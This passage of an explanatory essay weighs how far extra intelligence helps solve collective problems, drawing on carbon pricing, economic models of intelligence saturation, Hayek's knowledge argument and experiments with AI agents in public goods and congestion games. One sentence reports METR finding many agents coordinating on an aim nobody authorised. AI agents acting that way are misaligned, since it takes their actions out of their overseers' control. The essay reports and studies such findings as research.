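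The Canadian case is especially informative because the government had tried to compensate people. In its last year the charge added about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol and 15.3 cents to a cubic metre of natural gas. An Ontario family of four that used 2,000 litres and 2,200 cubic metres that year would have paid about C$690 and received a rebate of C$1,120, leaving it about C$430 ahead, ignoring any effect on other prices. Many Canadians nevertheless believed they were losing money. They saw the price whenever they filled the car, while the rebate arrived in their bank accounts four times a year.

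Mark Carney, the prime minister who ended the carbon charge, was an economist who had run the central banks of both Canada and Britain. He presumably understood the argument for a carbon price, but he faced an election against a party that had campaigned for years to abolish the charge.

### Why some of these reforms went further

The cases differ in who lost, who could act and how soon anyone could see a result:

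| Reform | Who stood to lose | Who could adopt it | First visible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New smallpox strategy | Few people, though some faced forced vaccination | Health officials in each country | An outbreak ends within weeks |
| Kidney exchange | Almost nobody | A few hospitals, then Congress to clarify the law | Two patients recover |
| Independent central bank | Politicians who wanted lower interest rates before elections | A finance minister and a parliamentary majority | Government borrowing may become cheaper within days |
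| Carbon price | Fuel companies, their workers and anyone who doubts the rebate | A parliament, and its successors must keep it | Emissions fall over years, and the climate benefit comes later still |

The number of people a new idea would hurt probably matters most to whether institutions adopt it. A two-pair kidney exchange takes nothing from other patients and removes two people from the waiting list. Some hospitals also tried a version in which a donor gave a kidney to a stranger on the list and the donor's own patient moved up. This could hurt patients with type O blood, who can accept only type O kidneys and might lose one to someone who had moved ahead of them. Doctors worried much more about this version, although the reasoning behind it was just as clever.

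Reforms are easier to start when a small body is in charge, but they can also be easier to stop. One minister could have ended the new strategy in Bihar, and a new prime minister ended Canada's fuel charge within weeks of taking office. The European Union's carbon market has survived since 2005, probably in part because many governments would have to agree to abolish it. The eradication of smallpox is much easier to preserve because nobody has to defend it at elections.

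Quick results help only if people interpret them correctly. The searches in Bihar made the figures look worse just when the method was starting to work.

These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can suggest these conditions but can't prove them. Carbon pricing differs from the other reforms in all three respects, so the comparison doesn't show which one matters. No one measured how intelligent the reformers were or tested whether slightly less able people would have found the same solutions a few years later.

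There are also counterexamples. Semmelweis's handwashing worked quickly and hardly anyone stood to lose much from it, but most doctors resisted it. The WHO's malaria campaign had over $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, much more than the smallpox campaign, but it failed. It had no vaccine, and many people carry malaria without symptoms, so searchers could not have found them with a picture of a rash, as they had found smallpox cases.

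## How much extra intelligence adds when other factors are limited

How much another clever planner could have helped the smallpox or malaria campaign depended on what else that campaign lacked. The smallpox campaign needed good ideas, but also jeeps, wages and a vaccine that survived the heat. The malaria campaign had far more money but no vaccine.

The marginal return to intelligence is what a little more of it adds when nothing else changes. Amodei explains this with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has ten single-seat planes, the tenth pilot puts another plane in the air, but the eleventh adds nothing until the air force buys another plane. Economists call such inputs complements because each is useful only with the other.

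### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei lists five factors that could hold back even a very intelligent AI, and he suggests ways around some of them:

| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at a fixed rate, and one experiment often has to wait for another | Laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
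| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | None suggested |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | A better system of trials, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of waiting for experiments and trials. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would cut the thinking to about two weeks, but the drug would still take just over six years. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than two more weeks. If the AI instead designed a test that halved the waiting, the drug would take about three years. Amodei expects that, in general, other factors will severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but that over time intelligence will "route around"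 them, except for physical laws.

That is plausible, but several of Amodei's workarounds need the same scarce inputs. An accelerator costs billions, and only a government can create a new jurisdiction. He also says the key question is how fast it all happens. Unless he specifies a speed, his claim is compatible with almost any record of progress.

Amodei does suggest two signs that a field has high returns to intelligence. In biology, the same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Both signs can have other explanations, though. A researcher with one big success gets more money and better students, which makes a second success easier.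 Amodei also mentions discoveries that came late because other scientists would not support them, so a delay can reflect a lack of support rather than a lack of intelligence.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that designs better AI. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes a footnote in which he says this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because marginal returns decrease. A participant objects that AI progress need not stop at the level of the most capable humans. Both could be right, since an AI far beyond human ability would still have to wait for cells to grow.

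### A formula in which intelligence saturates

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, turned the idea of complements into a model of the whole economy. They divide it into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely. The physical sector covers everything that requires a body or a machine on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching, however much thought these take. Total output is

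Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the physical sector's output, I is the intelligence sector's output, and τ is the weight of the physical sector, between 0 and 1. The number ρ determines how easily one output can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 2 and intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical inputs, firms will increase their ratio of intelligence to physical inputs by about 2%. The two are complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

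Take equal weights and set both inputs at 1, so that output also starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times the intelligence gives

Y = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82

More intelligence can only shrink the second term towards zero, so output never exceeds 1/0.5 = 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and the same increase gives

Y = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.33

In that case output has no upper limit.

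| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the intelligence | With 10 times | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

Doubling intelligence has nearly the same effect in all three rows, so early experience with AI may not reveal which row describes our situation. Any elasticity below 1 implies that output eventually saturates, but in the middle row the ceiling is 512 times present output, which would not be a practical limit for a long time.

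The height of the ceiling also depends on the weights. Kording and Marinescu's baseline has a weight of 0.20 on the physical sector and an elasticity of 0.6. If both inputs start at 1, output can rise to about 11 times its starting level, so the ceiling still leaves room for large growth. They chose that weight to illustrate a path on which wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more tasks, so it is not an estimate.

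When intelligence is abundant and the elasticity is low, adding physical inputs raises output more than adding intelligence does. In the first row, where intelligence is already at 10, doubling it raises output from 1.82 to 1.90, while doubling the physical input raises output to 3.33.

Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs as nearly fixed because they grow so slowly compared with AI. The amount of capital in the American economy grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 21 years. When they wrote, the price of having AI do a given task was halving roughly every six months, a fall of about 1,000-fold in five years. The average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. If AI learned to design much cheaper robots, physical inputs would grow faster and the ceiling would rise with them. Amodei has this kind of way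 around physical limits in mind, and a calculation that holds physical inputs fixed leaves it out.

### What evidence there is on the elasticity

Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. They borrowed the figure of 0.6 from Oberfield and Raval's estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The analogy is loose, because factory workers also lift, weld and drive. When Kording and Marinescu varied the elasticity to see how automation would affect wages, they tried values below 1, from 0.5 to 0.9. They also ran one scenario with an elasticity of 1.33, in which the saturation disappeared.

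The best indirect evidence comes from computers. The price of computing power fell by about half every two years for decades, yet information technology added at most about 1 percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Over twenty years, that makes a country about 22% richer, a large gain but far smaller than the growth in computing. School closures during the pandemic also fit the idea of complements. Pupils in American districts that taught online fell further behind, although a screen can convey the same lesson as a teacher in the room.

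Kording and Marinescu's other evidence is weaker. They cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity falls by 8–10% a year, so the number of researchers has to double every seven or eight years to keep progress steady. Productivity may be falling because scientists make the easy discoveries first, which would happen even with unlimited laboratories. Kording and Marinescu also cite Terman's study of gifted children and a finding that cognitive ability is slightly lower among the very highest earners than among people earning just below them. Those results concern which individuals get ahead, and they don't show what an economy with more intelligence would produce.

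A single elasticity for the whole economy is probably too simple, because software can replace a visit to the bank but not a water pipe. Kording and Marinescu point out that the average elasticity may also rise over time if people invent more remote substitutes for physical things.

### Where a scarce genius should work

How much extra intelligence adds also depends on what people use it for. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models an organisation with plenty of routine workers and few geniuses, where a manager decides who gets which question. The questions lie along a line of length 1, and people know the answer only to the one in the middle. The further a question is from the middle, the less the known answer reveals about it.

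Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer. Their work is worth 1 − d/q, where d is the distance from the known point and q is the distance at which extrapolation becomes worthless. Geniuses work out the exact answer, but this takes more effort as distance grows, so their work is worth 1 − ηd², where η measures how much effort new thinking takes. An AI genius works the same way but has a somewhat higher η. The table uses illustrative values of q = 0.25, η = 2 for humans and η = 3 for AI.

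| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Human genius's advantage over routine worker | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a scarce genius should work at a distance of 0.25, just where routine workers can no longer help. Closer in, the genius mostly duplicates what others can do, and further out the thinking costs more. (If new thinking is costly enough, the best place can lie slightly inside the routine workers' range.)

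Now suppose AI supplies an unlimited number of geniuses. Human geniuses should move to the most distant questions, because their advantage over AI, here d², grows with distance. At first the manager leaves the routine workers where they are and uses AI for the rest, including questions that nobody answered before. Later the manager reconsiders everyone's job. In the table, AI does at least as well as routine workers at every distance, so the routine workers lose all their work. They would keep some only if η for AI were above 1/q², or 16.

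In the model, routine workers alone produce an average of 0.25 of the possible value across all the questions, and AI geniuses alone produce 0.75. Introducing AI geniuses therefore adds 0.5. Perfecting them until they needed no resources to think would add at most another 0.25, bringing the total to 1, because the number of questions is fixed.

In this model, an answer has value as soon as someone has it. That may be roughly true for a doctor with an unusual patient. For clean water or a carbon tax, finding the answer is only the first of the three tasks in collective problem-solving, and Agrawal and colleagues do not model the other two. They also leave out pay, so in their model a routine worker loses the job to AI even if the worker is nearly as good and much cheaper.

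### When well-defined tasks become scarce

The economist Luis Garicano discussed this limited supply of questions in a comment on the model. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), he asks what stays scarce once AI is plentiful. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether AI is autonomous, meaning that it can complete a task without any human action.

- If there are more worthwhile tasks than computers to work on them, computing power is scarce. People are still useful because every problem they solve saves some of it.
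- If computing power is plentiful and AI is autonomous, tasks are scarce. The income goes to whoever owns the tasks, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.
- If computing power is plentiful but every task still needs a person somewhere, human time is scarce, and the income goes to workers.

Garicano gives radiology as an example of the last case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. By the next year AI models were beating radiologists on some tests, but demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels. Garicano attributes this to the variety of real cases and to legal liability, which both keep a person involved in each case.

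The supply of tasks can grow, but someone has to turn a messy need into a job that an AI can attempt and a customer can check and pay for. Suppose a solved task is worth $100 and the AI succeeds 80% of the time, so each attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a task costs $50, entrepreneurs will keep preparing tasks until computing power runs short. If it costs $90, they will stop, even if the AI costs nothing to run.

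Garicano applies his idea of preparation cost to jobs, but it is also useful for thinking about public problems. "Give this city clean water" is a very messy need, and much of the work is finding out who must agree and who will pay. Better AI might lower some of the preparation cost, for instance by writing specifications and checking results. Other parts of it depend on law, such as who is liable when the system fails. Garicano treats the cost as a fixed number, so we cannot use his model to estimate how far intelligence would reduce it.

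### Hayek on knowledge that no planner has

Amodei's "need for data" has an older, more political version in the debate over economic planning. In the 1930s and 1940s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that the board could never get the information. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Pieces of this knowledge are spread among people all over the economy and change every day, so even a more intelligent planner would lack it.

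Hayek's main example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to something else. Almost none of them know what happened, and they don't need to, because the price is the only information that bears on each firm's decision.

In this essay Hayek grants that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result. In a 1968 lecture he went further, arguing that competition uncovers facts that nobody would otherwise know. A baker may not know how many customers would pay $6 for a loaf until the loaves are on the shelf, and the customers may not know either. If so, even a perfect collection of existing knowledge would lack the knowledge that exchange creates.

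Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local know-how into records that a head office can copy, and it can process far more of them than any human manager. In their model, central control multiplies the value of a local manager's effort by λ if head office can coordinate that manager's shop with the others. The managers could get a share α of the uncoordinated value on their own. With N shops, of which head office can handle K, central control is certain to be better if

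λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops and α = 0.2, coordination needs to multiply the value of effort by 12 if the head office can handle ten shops. If AI lets the office handle all 100, a multiplier of just over 1.2 is enough.

Retailers have already moved some knowledge and decisions from shops to headquarters. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to schedule when each shop mixed dough and gave away samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Both examples fall well short of a planned economy. Walmart infers what people want from what they buy at prices that it and its competitors set, so it would not have this data without the shopping.

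Some of the disagreement is about what a machine can record. Statisticians lost the local knowledge Hayek described because they had to lump unlike things together. In his 2023 Khaleej Times column, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge. That seems too strong, because an AI can read millions of individual messages and receipts without averaging them first. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare cases and unusual preferences, for which there are few records, will remain harder.

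A more serious difficulty is that people may not want to share what they know. A manager who admits that the shop could sell more may get a higher target next year, and American officers in Vietnam had an incentive to report more enemy dead than they had counted. More processing power does not correct false reports, although comparing many sources may expose some of them.

The knowledge also might not flow only towards the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that head offices have know-how too, such as in marketing and supply chains. AI could give this know-how to a local restaurant owner, who would then no longer need a restaurant chain. He also has "quibbles" with drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm. His objection is fair, and the early evidence can't settle the matter because most of it comes from ordinary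 information technology rather than AI.

### Where the gains from AI have stopped so far

AI use now offers a more direct test of whether other factors limit the benefits of extra intelligence. In studies of particular tasks or occupations that Kording and Marinescu review, generative AI (which produces text, images or code) raised productivity by 15–56%. Studies of whole economies found much smaller gains. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users said they saved 5.4% of their time, but the average across all workers was 1.4% because most didn't use AI. Time saved also doesn't necessarily increase output, since workers may spend it on other tasks or longer breaks.

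These studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what the latest systems can do. But however good the AI is, speeding up one task doesn't necessarily lead to much more finished work. Suppose AI lets a software firm write three times as much code, while the people who decide what to build and test the results do no more than before. If coding and the rest of the work are the two inputs in the saturation formula, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the firm would release 1.5 times as much software. If it also doubled the rest of the work, it would release 2.4 times as much.

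Researchers could not work out the elasticity from real figures of this kind alone, though. If coding had a weight of about 31% instead of 50%, tripling the code would also raise releases by half at an elasticity of 2. They would first have to find out how much coding contributes to a finished program.

Kording and Marinescu also cite a 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues, based on interviews with businesses and company disclosures about AI projects. About 40% of firms had introduced general-purpose language models, but only 5% had succeeded with AI tools customised for their own business. Kording and Marinescu suggest this may be another sign of saturation. The low success rate could also just mean that customised tools are hard to set up, in which case it is weak evidence about how much they would add once they worked.

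Delay could also explain the small gains across whole economies, because firms need time to invest, train people and reorganise their work. If delay is the cause, output should catch up over the next few years even if AI gets no better. If the cause is a shortage of complements, such as people to test the code, output will rise much further only when firms add more of them.

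## Whether groups of more capable AI agents do better

Studies of people can only compare groups whose members already differ in ability, because nobody can raise everyone's intelligence while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can come much closer to doing this with AI agents, which are AI models that choose and take actions towards a goal. They can put four copies of one model into a situation, then replace them with four copies of a more capable one without changing the rules or the wording. They can also repeat the situation a hundred times with agents that remember nothing of earlier runs.

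The comparison is still imperfect, because two models usually differ in more than ability. Their developers may have trained them on different text and rewarded them for different behaviour. The cleanest tests use the same model with and without extra reasoning. (Reasoning models work through a series of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and other hard problems.)

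### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Many of these experiments use a public goods game, a social dilemma for a whole group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them all into a group project, which doubles them and splits the total equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets only 50 of them back.

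| Other players who contribute | A player's points after contributing | A player's points after keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping always brings a player 50 points more. Yet if everyone contributes, each player gets 200, and if nobody does, each gets 100.

Li and Shirado had each model play a single round 100 times:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Times it contributed | Reasoning model | Times it contributed |
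|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, but the drop was small for Claude, where the researchers compared the same model with reasoning on and off. They also prompted GPT-4o to reason. When it wrote out 15 steps before deciding, it contributed 33% of the time instead of 96%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut contributions by more than half.

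In a single round, a player earns the most by keeping the points, so the reasoning models may have understood the game better. More intelligent people also defected more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the instructions never told the models to maximize their own points. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, so the selfish goal came from the model.

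The researchers then formed groups of four from every mixture of GPT-4o and o1, and ran each mixture 100 times for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. (Full cooperation would add 4 × 100 × 10 = 4,000 points to a group's starting points, so these figures seem to leave out the starting points.) In groups with two of each, contributions began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it took a share of what GPT-4o contributed. But the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the whole group earned.

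Players in Proto and colleagues' experiments knew in advance that the game would repeat, and under that condition the higher scorers cooperated more. The models were not told this in advance, but every prompt after the first round stated that they would play again with the same group. The o1 groups still contributed only about 20% of the time.

### Adding rewards and punishments

Human groups often sustain cooperation by punishing people who don't contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same option. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. It then chose how many tokens to contribute to its group's shared pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members.

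Members of the group with sanctions each received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each reward cost one token and gave the receiver one, while each punishment cost one token and took three from the target. If nobody used sanctions, each agent would have 20 × 1.6 + 20 = 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round | Share contributing 5 or less |
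|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

The ordinary models again cooperated more than the reasoning models. The o3-mini rows show one model at three levels of reasoning effort. With more reasoning, it contributed more but earned less, and at high effort it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if no agent had done anything.

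Punishment probably explains much of this. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. At low effort, o3-mini punished about once for every five rewards, and at high effort it punished nearly as often as it rewarded. Punishment can still help a group if the threat of it is soon enough to keep members contributing, as seems to have happened in the 2006 human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted. People there punished more often than they rewarded, and they contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The high-effort result is also tentative, because the researchers could afford only one run of o3-mini at that setting, while they ran most models five times.

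### Agents that compete for limited capacity

Some shared problems require agents to take turns or stay out of one another's way. For instance, four electric cars may need a charging station that can serve only two at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies a game of this kind, in which each agent decides every round whether to request one unit of a resource, without talking to the others. If the requests fit within the resource's capacity, agents that asked gain a point and agents that held back lose one. If the requests exceed capacity, these payoffs are reversed.

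Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded a resource with a capacity of two in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If four agents each tossed a coin to decide whether to request the resource, three or more would request it, and so overload it, in about 31% of rounds (5 in 16).

Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models draw similar conclusions from the same history and therefore all request the resource at once. The evidence for this is thin, because their 43 runs also differed in the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness, which they warn may have distorted the comparison of model sizes. When three large models shared a resource with a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25% of rounds with instructions for every agent to be cautious to 89% with instructions for every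 agent to be optimistic. The agents' choices within these groups were almost uncorrelated, so they seem to have overloaded the resource mainly by asking too often, regardless of what the others did.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more sophisticated agents can cause more or fewer overloads, depending on the capacity of the resource they share. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them, and Johnson compared several kinds of group. In the simplest, each agent requested the resource at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. In the most sophisticated, the agents used different language models, adjusted their behaviour after each result and formed factions with agents like themselves. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest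 group had the fewest overloads. Above that point, the sophisticated groups had almost none.

The experiment is too limited to support the paper's title. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 124 and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They only predicted how many agents would ask next, and outside code turned the prediction into a decision. Johnson varied the mixture of models, the learning and the grouping, but never gave every agent more general ability. Johnson cites the comparison of larger and smaller models in the bar game as support for the title, but that comparison may be distorted.

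The change of sign may also have a fairly simple cause. In groups with factions, about three or four of the seven agents asked in an average round even when there was room for more. Suppose that agents just toss a coin, and compare them with agents whose chance of asking matches the capacity:

| How each of the seven agents decides | Overloads at capacity 2 | Overloads at capacity 5 |
|---|---|---|
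| Asks with probability capacity/7 | 32% | 36% |
| Asks with probability 1/2 | 77% | 6% |

Coin-tossers, which have no intelligence, do worse when capacity is scarce and better when it is plentiful. The switch comes when capacity is about half the number of agents. When capacity is plentiful, they also leave more of it unused, which a count of overloads does not measure. Johnson's result is a good reason to compare capacity with likely demand before installing such agents, but it is weak evidence about intelligence.

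### What happens in larger groups

Most of these groups had fewer than ten members. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs little computation to study much larger groups. They asked models to write strategies for a game, turned the strategies into programs, and let the programs play one another. Some prompts asked for strategies that served the group, and others asked for selfish ones. The researchers then simulated users who saw how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users.

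The study tested three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) in three social dilemmas. The table shows how well the groups did after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 100% is the best possible result.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs enough contributors | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

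The same models were available in groups of 4 and 64, so a lack of ability cannot explain the collapse. The public goods game doubles each contribution and splits it among the whole group. A contributor gets back half of each point in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64, so agents gain much more by free riding in the larger group.

Small groups also give cooperative users a better chance of being copied. If half of all users choose cooperative strategies, about one in 16 four-member groups will consist entirely of cooperators by chance, while a 64-member group almost never will. Groups made up entirely of cooperators do well, and other users imitate their members.

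In an earlier version of the study, newer models tended to produce worse results than older ones when users wanted to exploit others. This may be partly because newer models follow exploitative instructions better. Mistral 7B, a small and older model, wrote nearly the same strategies whether the prompt asked for cooperation or exploitation. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies defected so consistently that groups using them got the lowest possible score in the public goods game. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was an exception, as its groups did well in that game even under exploitative instructions.

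In the earlier version of the disaster game, some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies followed a rota, such as players with even numbers contributing in even rounds. This was a sensible way to share the work, but the other players had no way to learn about it. When they didn't follow it, these strategies stopped contributing to punish them. The group failed because the players had not agreed on a plan, rather than because they were selfish.

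### Results that point the other way

Capable models do not always cooperate less. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions, according to the studies Affonso cites.

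The trend in cooperation over successive models depends on the developer. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its two cheaper ones about 40%. The developer explained more of the variation than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

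The models also differed in how they played the end of a game. When they knew it would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A high cooperation rate doesn't necessarily produce a good result, since a model that keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects loses points.

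More capable models did better in GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fish stock and can talk to one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. The most capable models lasted longer, though even the best sustained the resource in only about half of the runs. The difference from the public goods game makes sense because GovSim agents also have to work out how much they can sustainably catch, and greater ability helps with that, much as it did for people who harvested tokens on a screen.

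More memory, another kind of capability, has no consistent effect on cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tests how models behave when they can see different numbers of past rounds. In a public goods game without extra reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated every time when it saw no history and about 70% of the time when it saw 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost every time however much it saw.

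### Agents that share a goal

In all the dilemmas so far, an agent could gain at the group's expense. Greater ability should be more likely to help when no agent can gain that way. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did not cooperate reliably even in this game, apparently because they did not distinguish it from a prisoner's dilemma. The newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated almost every time.

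The improvement is real, and greater ability plausibly caused it, although the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training. But the game had only two players, who did not have to divide up work or pass on information. It shows that abler agents recognise a common interest, but it does not show that they work well as a team.

Ability may matter more in a team than in a single agent. Suppose five agents each do one step of a job, and the job fails if any step is wrong. If their errors are independent, raising each agent's accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the team's success rate from 59% to 95%. Adding agents to check the work helps less if they are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes, like the identical solvers in the Hong–Page model.

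Anthropic said in 2025 that a team of AI agents, in which a lead model directed several helpers, beat the lead model working alone by 90% on the company's internal test of research questions. The team also used far more computing power, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from teamwork. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post by a scientist, argues that human societies have solved problems no individual could but also have ways of making themselves stupid, so their example doesn't show that agents will become collectively superintelligent.

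The value of good teamwork depends on its aim. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that many agents had coordinated on an aim that nobody had authorised.

### Prompts, training or incentives

If more capable agents cooperate less in some experiments and more in others, something besides ability must explain much of the difference. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of what that might be, with 3,950 games and five current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their total contributions fall short of 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the players know.

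If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes and the probability of disaster is p, each player can expect (1 − p) × 40. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so a group should contribute nothing when the risk is lower and meet the target when it is higher. At a risk of 10%, for example, each player can expect 36 units if nobody contributes.

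Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. At a risk of 10%, they therefore gave up about 16 of the 36 units they could have expected. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing brought no benefit. Someone who only counted how often these groups met the target would conclude that they cooperated very well.

The researchers then changed the original prompt, which described the pool as a "climate account" and said that the group must reach the target. Replacing this with neutral wording made little difference. When the researchers told each agent that only its own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna followed the incentives, contributing little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high.

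This behaviour probably comes more from training than from a lack of understanding. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy would pay more, several models gave the right answer at both low and high risk, but went on contributing the same amount. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, which may give the models a habit of contributing a fair share. The large differences between developers' models in Affonso's study also suggest that training is the cause, although neither study examined how the models were trained.

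A reasonable reading of the results on social dilemmas is that training and prompts largely determine an agent's goals, and greater ability helps it achieve them. A more capable agent told to exploit others would therefore exploit them more thoroughly. This would explain why o1 damaged its groups and why the newest models cooperate so reliably when interests coincide. It remains a guess until an experiment varies ability and goals separately, with models from several developers.

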